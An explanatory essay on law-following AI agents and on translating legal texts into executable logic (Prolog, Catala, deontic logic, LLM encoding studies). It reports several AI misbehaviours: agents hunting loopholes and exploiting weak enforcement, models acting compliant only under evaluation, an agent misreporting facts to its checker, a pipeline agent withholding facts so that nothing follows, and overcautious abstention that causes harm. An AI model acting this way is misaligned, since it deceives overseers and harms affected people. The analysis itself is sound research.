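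The test for substantial authority is objective, so the taxpayer's own beliefs are irrelevant. The regulations list the sources that count, including statutes, court decisions and certain official rulings, and exclude the opinions of tax professionals. An examiner can therefore repeat the analysis from the same sources, without having to investigate an AI agent's state of mind. However, the regulations contain no formula for deciding whether a set of authorities amounts to 40 per cent, so two competent examiners may still disagree. Under the regulations, substantial authority may also exist for opposite positions on the same item, so two agents could act in opposite ways and both comply.

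### Searching for gaps

The regulations also forbid taxpayers to count the chance that nobody will audit the return. The robot example shows why. Suppose park wardens notice only one crossing in five. The expected fine for crossing at full speed is then 0.2 × 0.65 × £10 = £1.30, which leaves an expected gain of £3.70, compared with £2.20 at walking pace and zero on the streets. An operator who cares only about expected gain will send the robot across at full speed, although a court would probably find that unlawful. If the wardens saw every crossing, both park routes would lose money on average and the operator would send the robot by the streets.

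Holmes recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the material consequences. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, contrasts this with what Hart called the internal point of view, in which people use rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. An agent with this attitude would obey the law without enforcement and probably respect its purpose as well as its wording. Kolt thinks this is desirable but "a tall order", since researchers still struggle to make agents reliably follow even their users' instructions.

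Kolt also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find all sorts of new loopholes, some beyond human comprehension. Barring the agent from counting on weak enforcement would not prevent this, because a search for profitable plans also turns up schemes whose legality the agent has overestimated. Suppose an agent considers 100 schemes, each with a 30 per cent chance of being lawful, and its estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About two of the schemes will then appear to have a better than even chance. An agent that requires at least 50 per cent will therefore carry out one of the schemes whose legality it has overestimated most. American tax law limits this kind of search by setting a higher standard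 for tax shelters, which are designed to exploit gaps in the law.

Hernandez Delgado sees a dilemma here. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording does not block, while one that follows its spirit has to infer the purposes behind legal rules. Inferring those purposes leads back to value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems good values, which law-following was meant to avoid. The first claim seems right, but the second may be too strong. To apply the danger reading, an agent needs a view of what a park byelaw is for, not a theory of the human good, and the text, earlier decisions and the council's records all constrain that view.

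Her other objection is harder to answer. Experiments have found that some models behave well when they appear to be under test and differently otherwise, so she expects "performative compliance" from agents that have learned to look lawful under evaluation. Checking every action before it happens is a partial remedy, because the check continues after deployment and does not depend on the agent's motives. But the agent often also supplies the facts. If it reports its speed as walking pace when it is going three times as fast, the solver will reach the wrong verdict even though its reasoning is valid.

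### When refusing is also unlawful

A cautious definition of compliance works only if the agent has a lawful alternative. The robot could always take the streets. But compliance also includes positive obligations, as Kolt points out, and an agent that has one may break the law by doing nothing.

Suppose another byelaw requires pavement robots to make way immediately for wheelchair users. On the street route, the robot meets a wheelchair user at a narrow point where the only free space is through the park gate. If it stops, it certainly breaks the pavement byelaw. If it pulls into the park at walking pace, it complies with the pavement byelaw and has a 60 per cent chance of complying with the park byelaw. Neither option is lawful on every reading or has a 75 per cent chance of being lawful, so an agent that applies either test and stops when no action passes would choose the option that is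 certain to be unlawful. An agent that used a 40 per cent threshold, or acted on a prediction of the court's decision, would go through the gate.

Abstention, a system's refusal to answer or act when its checks do not settle the question, is thus an action that also needs checking. A designer can list stopping among the options and tell the agent to take the option with the highest L when none passes. Looking further ahead also helps, because a robot that had checked the width of the pavement could have avoided the trap. The workshop proceedings give an example with far higher stakes. An autonomous weapon can endanger civilians by being too permissive, or endanger the soldiers who rely on it by wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target.

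Sometimes the law provides a procedure for acting despite doubt. An agent that prepares tax returns cannot decline to file just because one deduction is doubtful. The penalty for filing late is generally 5 per cent of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25 per cent. The agent can leave the deduction out or, if the deduction has a reasonable basis, claim it and disclose the doubt. British banks face a sharper conflict. A bank commits an offence if it processes a payment that it suspects involves the proceeds of crime, and it may commit another if it tells the customer why the payment has stopped. The bank can report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent. If it hears nothing for seven working days, it may proceed. An agent can follow such a procedure as easily as any other rule, provided that its designers have included it among the available actions.

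O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that an agent should avoid everything it predicts may be unlawful. People do not expect perfect compliance with every law, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If every robot avoids the park because one defensible reading forbids it, no prosecution will reach a court, and the meaning of "vehicle" will stay open unless the council clarifies it. But O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that if agents follow predictions of what courts will decide, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

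### Getting interpreters to agree

All these definitions would be easier to apply if interpreters disagreed less. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, try to reduce disagreement over how to interpret the written principles that developers use to train models. They begin with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe after being told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus.

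The experiment used 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models. Five open-source models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. These rules are vaguer than most statutes (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), so the models would probably disagree less about a precise law such as a speed limit.

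He and colleagues measure disagreement by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. With logarithms to base 2, five judges who all agree have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97. For the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, they then gave all five models the same interpretive instruction, chosen from twelve, and tested this over 5,000 conversations. Some instructions told the models to read a rule narrowly or broadly, and others adapted more specific principles that courts use to interpret statutes. Entropy was highest or nearly the highest for all five rules when the models received no instruction. The number of instructions that reduced disagreement varied by rule, from only a few to many.

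They also argue that narrowing the set of permitted interpretive strategies can never increase entropy, but it can. If nine strategies permit an action and one forbids it, the entropy is about 0.47, and it rises to 1 if the restriction leaves one strategy on each side. More importantly, models can agree and still be wrong. If five models all read "vehicle" narrowly, they will agree about the robot, but a court may disagree with all five. The workshop participants raised the same question about law-following agents, asking whether they should be textualists, who keep to the wording, or purposivists, who look to the aim. Whoever writes an agent's instruction makes that choice for every case the agent handles.

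The other method changes the rule itself. One model judges each scenario twelve times, using a different interpretive strategy each time, and a rule refiner rewrites the text to reduce disagreement among the judgments. Formally, the aim is to find the set of rules that minimizes disagreement in the scenario where it is greatest, with a penalty for undesirable changes such as straying too far from the original. He and colleagues report that this method also made judgments significantly more consistent, though twelve judgments from one model may agree more readily than judgments from twelve lawyers would.

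A developer may rewrite its own principles in this way, and a council could use the same method to test a draft byelaw before adopting it. People who encode an existing law can't rewrite it, but they can use the scenarios on which the interpreters disagreed as a list of questions for the lawmaker.

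## How legal text is turned into executable logic

Someone who encodes a law already in force has to take the text as it stands and decide how to represent each phrase in the program. Sergot and colleagues documented these decisions unusually well in their British Nationality Act project of the 1980s, describing the versions they discarded as well as the one they kept.

### Section 1 in Prolog

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom once the act is in force (from 1 January 1983) is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified code, half of that provision looks like this:

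```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, D),
    D is on or after 1 January 1983,
    parent(Z, X),
    citizen_on(Z, D)
```

The commas mean "and". The "or" in the text becomes a second rule, which ends with `settled_on(Z, D)` instead. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it tries to prove each condition in turn and asks the user when it has no applicable rule or fact.

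This version could not handle section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they have not become citizens under the earlier subsections. The program has to know when and under which subsection a person acquired citizenship, so the group changed the conclusion to "X acquires citizenship on date D under section S". The word "parent" caused more trouble. Section 50 treated a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 made a child legitimate if the parents later married. Somebody could become a parent, in the act's sense, years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. Such changes were easy while the program was small. Once it had hundreds of rules, the group found that the work each change took depended largely on luck, usually on whether they had chosen a convenient predicate at the start.

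They also filled gaps in the act, which does not state when a foundling becomes a citizen. The wording suggests the moment of birth, but the exact time is unknown, so the program uses the date the child was found. To correct the error that had denied foundlings citizenship, the group had the program check whether the parents were citizens or settled only if both had been identified. If either parent is unknown, the child is a citizen. If both parents are later identified and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw the citizenship, but the group found no provision in the act for doing so.

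Some short phrases required many rules. One condition covers a person who became a citizen "or would have done so but for his having died". The group wrote one set of rules for people alive on the relevant date and another for those who had died earlier but would otherwise have qualified. They found the work extremely tedious and thought the main difficulty was discovering what the drafter had intended.

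Leith (1986), in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, rejected the premise of such projects, that a statute contains clear rules which a programmer can copy out before officials and courts have applied them. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, he recalls that people in Britain saw Prolog as the de facto standard for this kind of legal software. The group's choice of statute partly supports his objection, since they picked this act because it was relatively self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, no case law had complicated it. However, they did not claim to simulate legal reasoning, and they found fewer ambiguities than they had expected. They also wrote that getting knowledge out of an expert, the hardest part of building an expert system, was "almost entirely absent" for legislation because the law is written down, but the act did not state the foundling's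 date of citizenship and they had to supply it.

### Exceptions and defaults

Laws often state a general rule and then remove some cases from it, sometimes many pages later. Suppose a separate act lets ambulances enter any park. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never removes a conclusion. From B ↔ (V ∧ P), a solver proves that an ambulance in the park breaks the byelaw, and it can still prove this after someone adds the exception, so the formulas contradict each other. The encoder has to rewrite the rule as B ↔ (V ∧ P ∧ ¬A), where A means "it is an ambulance", and repeat this for every later exception. Each change makes the formula look less like the byelaw and harder for a lawyer to check. With the rewritten rule, the solver also can't prove a breach until someone establishes that the vehicle is not an ambulance.

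Defaults solve both problems. Section 11(1) of the British Nationality Act makes certain people citizens "subject to" section 11(2), which excludes some of them. Sergot and colleagues ended their rule for 11(1) with the condition that 11(2) does not prevent the person from becoming a citizen, and put the details of 11(2) in a separate rule. Prolog treats the exclusion as not applying unless it can prove that it does. The same default, called negation as failure, had denied foundlings citizenship, but it is reasonable for exceptions because most people do not fall within them.

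Negation as failure is riskier for the main rule. Robert Kowalski, a member of the group, later pointed out in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* that it supplies the "only if" half of every definition, whether or not anyone intended it. In the park example, the encoder had to add "only if" by hand before the robot could prove that the street route complied. Prolog would have added it automatically, and the decision would not have appeared anywhere in the program.

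### Catala

Since the 1990s, the French tax administration has calculated taxes and benefits with an expert system that it has to update whenever the law changes. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala (2021) for this kind of work. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger describe Catala's two main ideas as a syntax close to legal reasoning and lawyers and programmers working in pairs.

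Take an invented housing allowance. Article 1 sets it at €200 a month, Article 2 at €260 for households with three or more children, and Article 7 at €150 for shared dwellings. In simplified Catala:

```
Article 1
  definition allowance equals €200

Article 2
  exception definition allowance
    under condition children >= 3
    equals €260

Article 7
  exception definition allowance
    under condition dwelling_is_shared
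    equals €150
```

Each block of code is placed beneath the article it encodes, so if the legislature amends Article 7, the programmer knows which block to change. The program checks the exceptions first and uses the base rule if none applies. A couple with one child in their own flat gets €200, or €260 with three children. A couple with one child in a shared dwelling gets €150.

With three children in a shared dwelling, both exceptions apply. The code gives neither priority, so the program reports a conflict and returns no amount. A conventional program that tested for children first and for sharing second would pay €260, so the order of two lines would decide a legal question. In Catala, the programmer has to ask the lawyer which exception prevails. If the lawyer concludes that Article 7 does, they mark it as an exception to Article 2 and the household gets €150. Catala also reports gaps.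 If Article 1 covered only tenants, an owner-occupier to whom neither exception applied would produce an error, whereas a Prolog program would return "no".

The drawback of this design, Lorenzo and colleagues note, is that the programmer has to commit to one interpretation. Catala can detect that two articles conflict, but not that the people encoding them have misread one, for example by counting an adult student as a child.

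### Obligations that other rules can defeat

Much of the law lays down what people must, may or must not do, and ordinary logic handles such rules badly. If an encoder writes "if there is an open complaint, the supplier does not close it" and a supplier closes one anyway, the rule and the facts contradict each other, even though the supplier has merely breached the rule. Deontic logic avoids the contradiction with operators for obligation [O], permission [P] and prohibition [F]. A program can then record both that the supplier was obliged not to close the complaint and that the supplier closed it.

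Defeasible deontic logic combines these operators with exceptions. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use it to encode part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. Two of the rules are:

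- r1: complaint ⇒ [O] ¬close
- r2: complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close

The arrow ⇒ means that the conclusion normally follows. A separate list, the superiority relation, records that r2 prevails over r1. To prove that a supplier may close a complaint, the program must find a rule with that conclusion whose conditions hold. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. If the consumer has consented, r2 applies and defeats r1, so the supplier may close the complaint. Without consent, r2 does not apply and the obligation in r1 stands. If the encoder forgets to record that r2 prevails, the two rules block each other and the program can prove neither conclusion.

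### Translation by a language model

A language model usually translates a law in four steps:

1. Choose the predicates. For the complaints clause, these include the complaint, the consumer's consent and the act of closing.
2. Draft the rules. Horner and colleagues split the code into short snippets, because some articles run to four or five pages, and give the model step-by-step instructions with three worked examples.
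3. Compile the result. A program checks that the rules are well formed, and a solver can check whether they are consistent with one another and with the facts of a case.
4. Repair the errors. The model receives the error messages and tries again.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* describes a system for Chinese criminal law (L4L in one version of the paper, L4M in another) that uses the Z3 solver for the last step. When Z3 finds a contradiction, it returns the smallest set of formulas that cannot all be true. One model traces these back to the text, and the agent that supplied them must revise or drop them. After three rounds, human jurists can take over.

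Repairing an encoding can also make it less faithful to the law. A contradiction shows that some formulas conflict but not which one is wrong, and dropping a correct fact removes the error message just as dropping a mistaken one does. Something similar happened in the pipeline of *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), where an agent sometimes extracted no facts when the expected answer was "false", so that nothing would follow from the rules. One precaution is to test the encoding on cases with known answers. The criminal-law pipeline in *Which Changes Matter* (2026) checks that such cases trigger the expected articles and clauses, although this can only find errors that affect the chosen cases.

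Some systems let the model do the formal reasoning itself. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared this approach with answering directly and with translating the text for an SMT solver. The models were most accurate when they did the formal reasoning themselves, but they also misread formulas, added assumptions missing from the text and gave plausible answers without running the solver. The solver's results were more conservative because it accepted only what strictly followed. When the model does the reasoning itself, a third party also has no proof to check.

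### What the scores measure

Lorenzo and colleagues collected 591 French provisions that people had translated into Catala, covering housing benefit, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. They used 416 for training, 86 for validation and 89 for testing. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid code for 2 per cent of the test provisions. With 16 similar examples, the share rose to 89 per cent. The best model they trained on the data, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reached 93 per cent. It scored 61 per cent on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference version in wording, structure and data flow.

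None of these measures involves running the code on a household and checking the payment it calculates. In one test, a model lost marks for writing "up to 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May", though the two mean the same thing. In another, it left out an exception introduced by the French for "except". The benchmark also gives the model the human encoders' definitions of the relevant concepts and data types, so the model skips most of the first step, choosing the predicates.

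That step was the main source of error when Horner and colleagues split the work between two models. They tested eight models on 22 snippets of the telecommunications code, which experts had encoded as 52 rules using 69 terms. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 44 had the same conclusion as an expert rule, but only 36 also had the same conditions. GPT-4o, after training on 44 other snippets, matched 36 expert rules while writing only 45. The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in the comparison with the expert version.

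Using terms consistently was much harder for the models. The experts used a single predicate for a complaint that the supplier can resolve within 15 days, while most models invented several, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`. A fact recorded under one name does not trigger a rule that uses another. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of the terms they had already used, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. The comparison also counted some good work as errors. For example, the code gives consumers who ask for urgent treatment a right to certain information, and some models encoded the duty to provide it, but the experts had left it out. The expert version is only one possible encoding, since experienced coders who work separately rarely write the same rules.

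Nguyen and colleagues relied on human review instead of a reference encoding. For an article of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, one agent drafts a scenario, a set of rules and a list of facts. Four other agents score the scenario, the syntax, the logic and the legal content out of 100, and a sample passes if its average is above 70. A sample that scored 15 for legal content and 90 for each of the others would therefore pass. Six reviewers selected 120 relatively clear samples from the 400 that passed and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the results. Nguyen and colleagues report no accuracy rate and do not name the model, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur.

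The pipeline worked well for rights that depend on a list of conditions, such as the right to take one's data to a competitor. It failed in a scenario about an employer that wanted detailed medical data from its occupational health provider. The GDPR has an exception that lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine. The encoding treated the whole health programme as one unit, so it extended the exception to the employer's personnel department and classified the department's use of the data as lawful. The rules were consistent and the program ran correctly, but a legal reviewer could see the mistake because the law requires a separate assessment of each organisation and purpose.

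The test of L4M used judgments from 11,200 Chinese criminal cases. GPT-4o encoded the statutes, and o4-mini did most of the other work. In the encoding, each article has a condition that determines whether it applies, and each clause links a condition, such as a quantity of drugs, to a sentencing range. In one case, a man with earlier drug convictions had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver ruled out the three heavier ranges, leaving a maximum of three years. The system then proposed two years, while the court had imposed one year and two months.

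L4M was best at identifying the articles that courts had applied. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 for specific offences, against 0.70 for GPT-4o. For general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders, it was 0.35, against 0.24 for the next best model. When L4M had to find the articles itself, the sentences it predicted were off by an average of 17.3 months, against 16.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet without a solver. When every system received the correct articles, L4M had the smallest error, 12.1 months. Some error is inevitable because the statute sets a range and the judge chooses a sentence within it.

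Without Z3, L4M's average error rose to 25.3 months. All three scores reported for this variant are identical to those of GPT-4o with a search tool for statutes, so the variant had probably lost much more than the solver, and the increase is not strong evidence that the solver itself helped.

The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably produce better drafts. But a better similarity score would not show that a household receives the right allowance.

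### The cost of encoding

Horner and colleagues report, anecdotally, that an experienced coder can encode four to five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Fariba Sadri encoded 50 pages of the British Nationality Act in two months, or little more than one page per working day. At four to five pages a day, one person would need 700 to 875 working days to encode the French tax code, which is about 3,500 pages long, and the legislature would amend it in the meantime.

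A model can draft rules in minutes, but none of these studies measured how much time that saves overall. Lorenzo and colleagues leave the question to future work. They think generated code could help a lawyer and a programmer working as a pair, but don't claim that anyone can use it as is. The time saved depends on how long the review takes. Of the 57 rules o3 wrote, 21 did not fully match an expert rule, and 16 expert rules had no full match. A reviewer who doesn't know which ones these are has to compare every rule with the legal text and look for what is missing. This may still be faster than writing the rules from scratch, but probably not when the model has used three names for the same thing.

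### Choices the text leaves to the encoder

Most of the errors and repairs above come from decisions that the legal text does not make. They fall into six groups.

| Choice | What the encoder decides | How it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Which predicates exist, and which phrases share one | A rule about 15-day complaints never applies, because the facts use another name |
| Granularity | How finely to separate people, actions and purposes | An employer benefits from its health provider's exception |
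| Scope of connectives | Whether "and", "or" and "except" cover one item or several | A supplier needs both consent and compliance, when either would do |
| Defaults for missing facts | What the program assumes when nobody has supplied a fact | A person whose identity is still unverified has no right to her data |
| Rounding | When to round, and in which direction | An allowance differs by a few euros a year |
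| Time periods | When a condition must hold, and when an amount expires | A household receives an out-of-date amount |

A program has to handle even small details such as rounding. Suppose an allowance works out at €100.50 a month. Rounding each payment up to €101 gives €1,212 a year, while rounding the yearly total gives €1,206. If the law contains no rule on rounding, either method is defensible.

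Dates caused several errors in the Catala benchmark. In one French housing provision, the human encoders set an amount to expire at the end of September 2023, but a model set it to expire at the end of December. If the encoding also contains the new amount from October, two definitions cover the same three months and Catala can report the conflict. Otherwise, the program keeps using the old amount through December without warning.

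A compiler would find few of the problems in the table. A program could expose many vocabulary errors by listing predicates that appear in a rule's conditions but that no other rule or user supplies. But a formula that wrongly uses "and" instead of "or" is still well formed, and an exception that covers too many people may not contradict anything. Even with only two reasonable options for each of the six choices, a single provision has 2⁶ = 64 possible encodings.

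## What happens when many people or models encode the same law

Encoders often make these choices without noticing them. Comparing separate encodings of the same law reveals the choices. Researchers have done this with programming students, with teams that paired a programmer and a law student, and with language models.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit is the standard example of a clear rule. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, tested whether it is clear enough to program. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers, working without collaborating, each wrote a program that counted the speeding violations on an hour-long commute and issued mock tickets for them.

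The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers gave them speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits compiled by hand. One group was asked to implement "the letter of the law". The researchers also wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and a lawyer check it, and explained it aloud to one of the groups.

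For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. A hypothetical drive shows how they can differ so much. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the sensor takes one reading per second. The driver does 53 km/h for 60 seconds, drops to 50 for one second, and then does 58 for 20 seconds.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
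|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 80 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 km/h above the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 km/h above the limit | 0 |

With a sensor that takes ten readings per second, the first program would issue 800 tickets for the same drive, and the others would issue no more than before. All four programs have exact data on the speed and the limit. They differ in how many offences they count in a continuous stretch of speeding and how much excess speed they tolerate. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer stretch made the offence more serious. Speeding laws had little need to settle the number of offences when a police officer took a single reading with a speed gun.

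The researchers attribute the spread to such assumptions and legal interpretations, including whether to enforce the letter of the law or its intent, which might tolerate minor infractions (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)). Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued tickets far more often than a police officer would. Hills also pushed the car over the limit when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who had tried to comply. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

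The spread matters less to an agent that checks its actions in advance than to a driver who has already broken the limit. If the agent never exceeds 50 km/h, none of the four programs in the table would issue a ticket, however they count offences. Because of the hills, it would have to aim a little lower, perhaps at 46 km/h. But this works only when it is safe to err in one direction. A program that decides whether someone can escape a debt has no safe direction, because it harms the debtor if it is too strict and the creditor if it is too lenient.

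### Adding a lawyer

The West Point students had no legal training. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether adding a law student to a team helps. The 19 computer scientists and six law students formed nine teams of one or two computer scientists and six teams that paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build a web page that asks people about their debts and predicts whether part of the United States Bankruptcy Code applies to them.

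Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt covered three kinds that usually survive: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, child support and alimony, and educational debts such as student loans. Bankruptcy can still cancel educational debts if repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependants.

Escher and colleagues chose an excerpt with a clear part and an open one. The clear part is that each debt has to be assessed separately, as courts agree, so someone who owes child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may still be able to cancel the loan. Only two of the 15 tools got this right, one from a mixed team and one from a team without a law student. Several programmers thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan, and some of them found this odd but encoded it anyway. Others thought that anyone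 who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

Some tools went wrong because they stopped too early. Suppose a tool asks about fraud, child support and student loans in turn and gives its answer at the first "yes". Of the eight possible combinations of these debts, the tool gives complete advice for the four with at most one kind of debt and incomplete advice for the four with two or more, so a programmer who tests each debt on its own will never see the error.

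Several law students explained the statute correctly, but their teams still built incorrect tools. The law student interpreted the text and the programmer wrote the code, and in five of the six mixed teams they communicated through a written outline or flowchart. These plans often left out what should happen to someone with several kinds of debt, or where a path should end, but the programmers treated them as authoritative. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any fault must lie in the plan, and they left the tool as it was. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

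Both successful teams talked more about the substance. In the mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the program files worked and finally wrote the plan as pseudocode, an informal version of program code. The other team succeeded because one partner doubted the other's reading and checked it on a consumer law website. One correct tool out of six and one out of nine are too few to show whether a law student improves the odds, but they do show that adding one doesn't guarantee a correct tool. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to firms with large budgets and long timelines, since their participants were students and recent graduates who built a tool in an afternoon.

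Legal knowledge made a clearer difference in how teams encoded "undue hardship". American courts use two tests for it. The stricter Brunner standard requires debtors to prove that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living if they repay, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The more lenient test weighs all the circumstances. None of the nine teams without a law student recognized the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six copied it into a question for the user, making it an input predicate for the debtor to judge, usually with little or no guidance. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where it means hardship for the employer. One ignored the exception and told all users that student loans could not be cancelled.

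All six law students recognized the ambiguity. One refused to encode the phrase and sent users to a lawyer. The other five thought a program needed sharp categories, and made the test stricter to get them. Several replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, then about $30,000 for a household of four, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal necessities, but judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

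The speeding programs erred in both directions, from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every reading, whereas these five tools were all too strict. Comparing the tools only with one another would have made their shared error look like agreement about the law.

The participants had also judged their own work. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks without legal training record its output as the official result of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the use on a website, but none accepted the use in court.

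### Searching for every case of disagreement

In both experiments, the researchers compared programs on particular inputs (a single commute or a set of invented debtors), so they would have missed any difference that those inputs didn't trigger. Vernie and Grabmair developed a method that searches for all the differences between two encodings, and applied it to encodings by nine language models from nine companies.

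The study covered ten provisions of European Union law, including the lawful grounds for processing personal data, the right to erasure, unfair terms in consumer contracts and the practices that the AI Act prohibits. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result and refers little to other laws. Nine models each received the text of every provision and the legal consequence to be decided, and had to write the checklist that a legal expert would use. Each checklist is a tree with the consequence, such as "this practice is prohibited", at its root. Each branch divides into narrower conditions joined by "and", "or" or their negations. The models produced 90 trees. The nine trees for each provision form 36 pairs, so there were 360 pairs to compare.

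Two trees rarely use the same conditions. One may have a single condition for whether a person requested erasure, while another has separate conditions for a request by post and a request online. A language model therefore first matches the trees by grouping the conditions that express the same legal concept. The comparison then uses the deepest concepts the two trees share as its variables and leaves out everything below them.

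Vernie and Grabmair illustrate this with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has requested erasure. The text contains neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b). Let b mean that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired and e that the person has requested erasure. The organisation may keep the data:

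- under encoding A, if b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e), so either ground is enough for deletion;
- under encoding B, if b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e), so deletion requires both.

The two formulas give different answers exactly when b is true and only one of p and e is true. For example, a hospital has a legal basis for keeping a patient's records, the period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Encoding A requires deletion and encoding B lets the hospital keep the records.

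With three variables, a person can find such cases by hand. For larger trees, a solver does it in a loop:

1. The solver looks for any combination of true and false conditions on which the two encodings give different answers.
2. The program removes conditions from that combination one at a time, as long as those that remain still guarantee a difference. What is left is an edge case.
3. The program rules out every combination that the edge case covers and returns to step 1. When the solver finds no more combinations, the list covers every difference.

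Suppose both encodings accept either consent or a statutory duty as a legal basis. The solver might find a case with consent, a statutory duty, an expired period and no request. The program can drop the duty from this case, because consent alone provides a legal basis. It then has to keep consent, because without it there might be no legal basis, in which case both encodings would give the same answer. The resulting edge case is "consent, expired period, no request", which covers organisations with and without a statutory duty.

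The list is complete only for the concepts that the two trees share, and only if the matching is right. Vernie and Grabmair could not measure the accuracy of the matching, because two legal experts might well match the same conditions differently. Instead they ran three candidate models five times on each of three provisions and chose Claude Opus 4.6, the only one that matched consistently on all three. A consistent model can still make the same mistake each time. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the nine encoders, so its reading of a provision may have influenced which concepts it treated as the same.

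### Half of the pairs

When two trees have almost nothing in common, the comparison has hardly any conditions to test, so it treats the encodings as equivalent by default. Vernie and Grabmair therefore measured coverage, the share of each tree that takes part in the comparison. In the data example, all five concepts in encoding A take part, as do five of the seven in encoding B, which divides the erasure request into two channels. The pair's coverage is the geometric mean, √(1 × 5/7) ≈ 0.85. Of the pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97 per cent were equivalent, which is almost no evidence that the models agreed.

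For the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4, the rate was about half. If the law has one right answer in every case, two encodings that answer a possible case differently cannot both be faithful. Most of these provisions have been in force for years, and the models were among the strongest available in early 2026, so this is a poor result for anyone who hopes to build proofs on a single generated encoding.

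Pairs with more shared structure did not agree more. In the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, only 42 per cent were equivalent, and the rank correlation between coverage and the number of edge cases was 0.09, or practically zero. The data example shows why. Its two trees have the same concepts in the same places and differ only in that one has an "or" where the other has an "and".

A pair had up to 58,283 edge cases, but the count is a poor measure of how serious a disagreement is. One edge case with a single condition could affect most real disputes. Thousands of others may describe combinations that never occur, such as a company that is both below and far above the same turnover threshold, because the solver treats the shared conditions as independent.

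The models also differed in how often they disagreed with the rest, from 32 per cent of pairs for Qwen 3.5 to 71 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vernie and Grabmair point out that these rates do not rank the models by quality. If eight models made the same mistake, the one that encoded the law correctly would disagree most often.

### Real controversies and plain mistakes

Because no lawyer will read 58,283 edge cases, Vernie and Grabmair grouped them by where in the trees the difference arises and kept the shortest from each group, which left 148 for the ten provisions. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each one into a short story that ends with a question.

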